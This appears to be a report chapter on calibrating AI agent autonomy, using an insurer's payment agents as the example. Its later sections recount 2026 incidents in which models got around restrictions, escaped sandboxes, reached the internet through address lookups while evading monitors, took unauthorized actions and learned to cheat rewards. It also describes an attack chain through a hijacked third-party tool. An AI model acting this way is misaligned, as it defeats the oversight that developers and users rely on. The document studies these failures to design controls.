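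Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so companies can largely choose how much autonomy to give a system.

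For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. This duty therefore probably doesn't apply to the insurer's burst-pipe claims, but it would apply to an agent that priced health insurance. Other laws may apply in either case, so an insurer should get legal advice on its own situation.

### Levels for the combined system

If the assessment agent proposes a payment, a second agent approves it, and the payment agent sends it, then the log shows an approval even though no person took part. The insurer therefore also has to set a level of autonomy for the whole chain, counting only approvals made by people.

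The Five Eyes agencies recommend dividing roles among agents, for instance so that the agent that reads documents can't also act on them. This limits the damage that one faulty or hijacked agent can do, but it helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. In the example in "Errors that a group shares: false consensus and drift", the reviewing model caught only 36% of the wrong decisions. The insurer should use a figure like this for d when it applies the review rule to an approving agent.

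Agents with narrow functions can also have a wide reach when they work together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer support system that includes a scheduling tool from another company. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the support agent's outdated permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A risk assessment of the scheduling tool alone might well have rated it harmless.

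The insurer can set the combined level of autonomy by tracing each path from an outside input to an action that is hard to undo, and looking for the last person who could stop that action.

| Path | Last person who could stop it | What the insurer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice → record → recommendation → payment of $300 | Nobody | An automated check of the whole run before payment, and a daily cap |
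| Repair quote → price guide → recommendation → payment of $1,000 | A clerk who sees only the recommendation | A clerk's approval of the edit to the guide, with several quotes on screen |
| Email → new bank account → payment | The employee who changes the account | A call to the phone number already on file |

Agents with a limit on each action also need a limit on the total. With 1,000 claims a day and a limit of $300 a payment, the agents could send $300,000 a day without human approval, even with only one payment per claim. If small payments normally total $80,000 a day, the insurer could stop them at $100,000 until a manager raises the cap. It should also add up the payments on each claim, so that splitting a payment doesn't avoid review. The cap would delay some honest claims after a storm, but it would limit the damage when something goes wrong.

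Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes a similar limit in IMDA's framework. Before its agent runs the monthly payroll, the human resources director sets the total the agent may transfer and the employee records it may use. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. A cap on the total limits the loss, but it can't detect two employees' salaries going to each other's accounts.

Agents that come with purchased software can also extend a chain without anyone planning it. By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, restricts such agents to the product they came with, because suppliers may not have thoroughly tested actions that cross into other systems. The insurer could do the same with an agent built into its accounting software, so that the agent can't edit claims.

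Someone should be responsible for the combined level of autonomy as well as the level for each function. Otherwise, after a bad payment, the people responsible for the assessment, approval and payment functions could each correctly report that their own agent had stayed within its limits.

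## Raising and lowering autonomy as evidence comes in

When the insurer chooses a level of autonomy for a new agent, it has to guess how often the agent will fail. It can replace the guess with evidence by starting at a low level and raising it in stages. For payments of up to $300, the stages might be:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | The agent proposes payments on real claims, but clerks decide without seeing its proposals | Thorough checks put its error rate below a limit that the insurer set beforehand |
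| 2. Act with approval | A clerk releases each payment | The error rate stays low on the live payment system, and clerks catch most planted errors |
| 3. Act within limits | The agent pays alone, up to $100,000 a day in total, and staff check every payment afterwards | The error rate is still below the limit, no serious failure has occurred, and the emergency stop works in a test |
| 4. Act with sampling | The same limits apply, but staff check only alerts and a random sample | – |

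In the first stage the agent can't pay anyone, and it can't influence the clerks because they never see its proposals. The insurer should check some of the cases where the agent and the clerk agree, since both may have made the same mistake. This stage doesn't test how the agent would use the live payment system or how fraudsters would adapt once its decisions took effect.

Not every function should reach the fourth stage. The insurer has good reason to leave refusals to a clerk, however well the agent does.

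### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, the insurer sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the insurer can exclude failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. To exclude rates above 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean runs, or 30 days of claims. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a failure every ten days on average.

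The number of runs the insurer needs depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example, reviewing a $300 payment stopped being worthwhile once the error rate fell below 1.25%, so 240 payments without an error would justify reviewing only a sample.

Demanding a perfect record can also hold back a good agent. One with an error rate of 0.5% would complete 300 runs without an error only 22% of the time. The insurer can allow a few errors if it checks more runs:

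| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to exclude rates above 1% | Runs needed to exclude rates above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |

The insurer should choose the number of runs before testing starts. If it started a new batch of 300 runs after every failed batch, an agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean batch in ten attempts. Starting again is fair only if the insurer has fixed the cause of the failure.

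A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If checks catch a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3/(n × d). If they catch half, the insurer needs 600 clean runs to exclude rates above 1%. Thoroughly checking 30,000 claims at 20 minutes each would occupy 56 reviewers for the whole 30 days. At 50 claims a day, the same 30,000 would take 600 days.

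### Related runs and new models

The insurer's agents share a price guide, so one bad edit can spoil a whole day's claims. In the extreme case, each day's claims all succeed or fail together. After 30 days, the insurer would then have 30 independent observations, not 30,000, and could rule out only a rate of bad days above about 10%. If one day in a hundred were bad, it would have a 74% chance of seeing 30 good days in a row. A month with no failures and no storms also gives the insurer little evidence of how the agents would handle a storm.

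Switching to a new model also weakens the inference, because the 30,000 runs are evidence about the old one. The new model may fail in ways the old one never did, even if it makes fewer errors overall. For example, a long clean record with OpenAI's earlier models would have wrongly suggested that the persistence of its long-running model wouldn't be a problem.

The insurer can replace some of the lost evidence by running the new model on stored claims in a sealed copy of its systems. This tests whether the model reads documents and calculates payments correctly, but not how customers or other agents respond to it. The insurer should also ask its supplier not to change the model without notice, or it may not know that its evidence is out of date.

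### When to lower autonomy

The insurer should decide in advance what will lead it to lower the level of autonomy, since a manager who has just announced savings from automation may be reluctant to scale it back.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious incident | Stop the function or require approval at once, before anyone knows the cause |
| A rising error rate | Check every payment again until staff find the cause |
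| A new model | Return to the first stage, using stored claims and then live ones |
| A new tool or permission | Require approval for every function that could use it |
| A new agent in the group | Test the group together, then require approval for the functions the new agent can affect |

Adding an agent matters even if it is a copy of an existing one, because an eleventh assessment agent would create ten new pairs that the insurer has not tested.

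The insurer needs an error-rate threshold that ordinary variation will rarely cross. Suppose the rate is normally 1% and staff check 50 payments a day, or 350 a week. They should find 3.5 errors in an average week, and nine or more in only about one week in a hundred. The insurer could therefore lower autonomy whenever staff find nine or more errors in a week, and would seldom do so needlessly. If the error rate tripled, the insurer would have about a 72% chance of reacting within the first week.

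Lowering an agent's autonomy should be easier than raising it, because an unnecessary reduction delays some payments, while a mistaken increase may go unnoticed until customers have lost money. One person on duty should be able to lower the level, but raising it should require the evidence for the higher level.

### Growing trust and demonstrated reliability

People often give agents more autonomy without counting failures, as Anthropic's February 2026 usage study illustrates. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in about three months, then shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests a rapid influx of new users and the end of the holidays may explain the decline.

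Users with 750 sessions turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of Claude Code's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

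These figures may not even show that individual users came to trust Claude Code more. The comparison covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to delegate from the start, while more suspicious users may have left. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and some users may have changed that setting only because they disliked it. In August, Anthropic made automated approval the default on several plans, so autonomy can now rise without any change in users' trust.

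The study's best evidence of reliability comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Anthropic cites this as evidence of a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't publish the success rates. They could have risen from 30% to 60%, which would still leave four tasks in ten unfinished or wrong.

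People were also less involved in complex tasks, which are probably the hardest to check. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks also fail more often, the users who grant the most autonomy are taking risks that the study doesn't measure.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 5 actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Much of that gap reflects other differences in the work and the users. After Anthropic controlled for these, each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with about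 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top.

Sessions with more knowledgeable users also went better. Users with at least intermediate knowledge achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 28–33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. A model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the work. If the pattern is real, some of an agent's reliability comes from the person instructing it. An insurer whose best assessors get excellent results from an agent would be wrong to use those results to justify removing the assessors.

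### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both lowered autonomy or halted work in 2026. Much of the halted work was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the results.

| Announcement | Trigger | What the company halted | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | A long-running model got around restrictions | Staff access to that model | New safeguards, tested on earlier failures |
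| OpenAI, 7 and 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's possible ability to carry out serious cyberattacks | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Stronger isolation and monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Claude models reached real systems during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, and new rules for outside testers |
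| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | All training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on its own defences |

Several weeks after restoring limited access to the long-running model, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. It did not publish how many sessions the report covered, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

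The August restrictions on Astra did not follow a failure by the model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. The insurer could likewise tighten its limits when a new model becomes able to do more damage, without waiting for damage to occur.

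Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each workload separately, and some needed changes before they could resume. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

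OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, although some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. It also includes some evidence of alignment. In tests based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests. If it was 30, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 10%. The larger runs OpenAI had held back were also for future versions of Astra, so results for the current version support restarting them only indirectly.

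On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions by using the system that looks up internet addresses to pass questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity applied here, staff missed it by about two hours. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

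OpenAI resumed its other frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and published its account on 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and large-scale attacks on them by OpenAI's own models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, in those tests, agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying that no route exists.

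So far, outsiders can't confirm that the repairs are enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

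Anthropic's pauses in training followed three incidents in which its models reached real systems because an outside tester had left internet access open. They also followed AISI's separate tests with Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed an updated monitor.

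Anthropic had set a more precise condition in April, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and each had to pass a new review before it could return. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

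None of the companies' published conditions includes a maximum failure rate. Most require the company to install safeguards, which is easier to verify but doesn't show how well they work. The insurer should require both the safeguards and evidence that they work, for example that the payment limit is in force and that 300 attempts to get around it have failed.

### Can limited deployment be a safe way to learn?

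OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should release a model to a few people, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong and turn each failure into a new test. The evidence supports the claim about the limits of testing. OpenAI's tests before internal release missed the long-running model's persistence, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found.

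But the effects of a limited deployment can spread beyond it. OpenAI's model published its results in a public code repository. The company quickly withdrew them, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. This did no harm, but if the model had published a stolen password or a customer's medical file, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

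Fixing observed failures may also leave their cause in place. A commentator at the newsletter thezvi welcomed OpenAI's pause and its openness, but objected that developers now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment causes practical problems for a planned release. OpenAI did more than add monitors, as it also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, but its replay showed that the model still took some unwanted actions.

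Developers can learn about some severe failures without risking them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in scenarios where another model simulated the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same cybersecurity scenarios. The difference supports the idea that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

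Both companies also had gaps in how they safeguarded tests of their agents, which staged release alone would not have closed. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of agents but not the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its defences and later concluded that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The insurer should therefore also apply its limits to test copies of its agents, particularly if those copies can reach real accounts.

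Limited deployment suits failures that the insurer can notice, absorb and undo. It can notice and absorb a few wrong $300 payments, and sometimes undo them, and the $100,000 daily cap limits the loss if many go wrong at once. It can't reliably notice, absorb or undo a leak of every customer's medical records. To rule out a leak rate above one in a million claims, the insurer would need 3 million claims handled without a leak. That would take more than eight years, and a single leak would be the disaster it wanted to prevent. The insurer should instead make the agent unable to cause such a leak alone, for instance by letting it open only the file for its current claim. People and other agents should attack that restriction in a sealed copy before any real customer depends on it.
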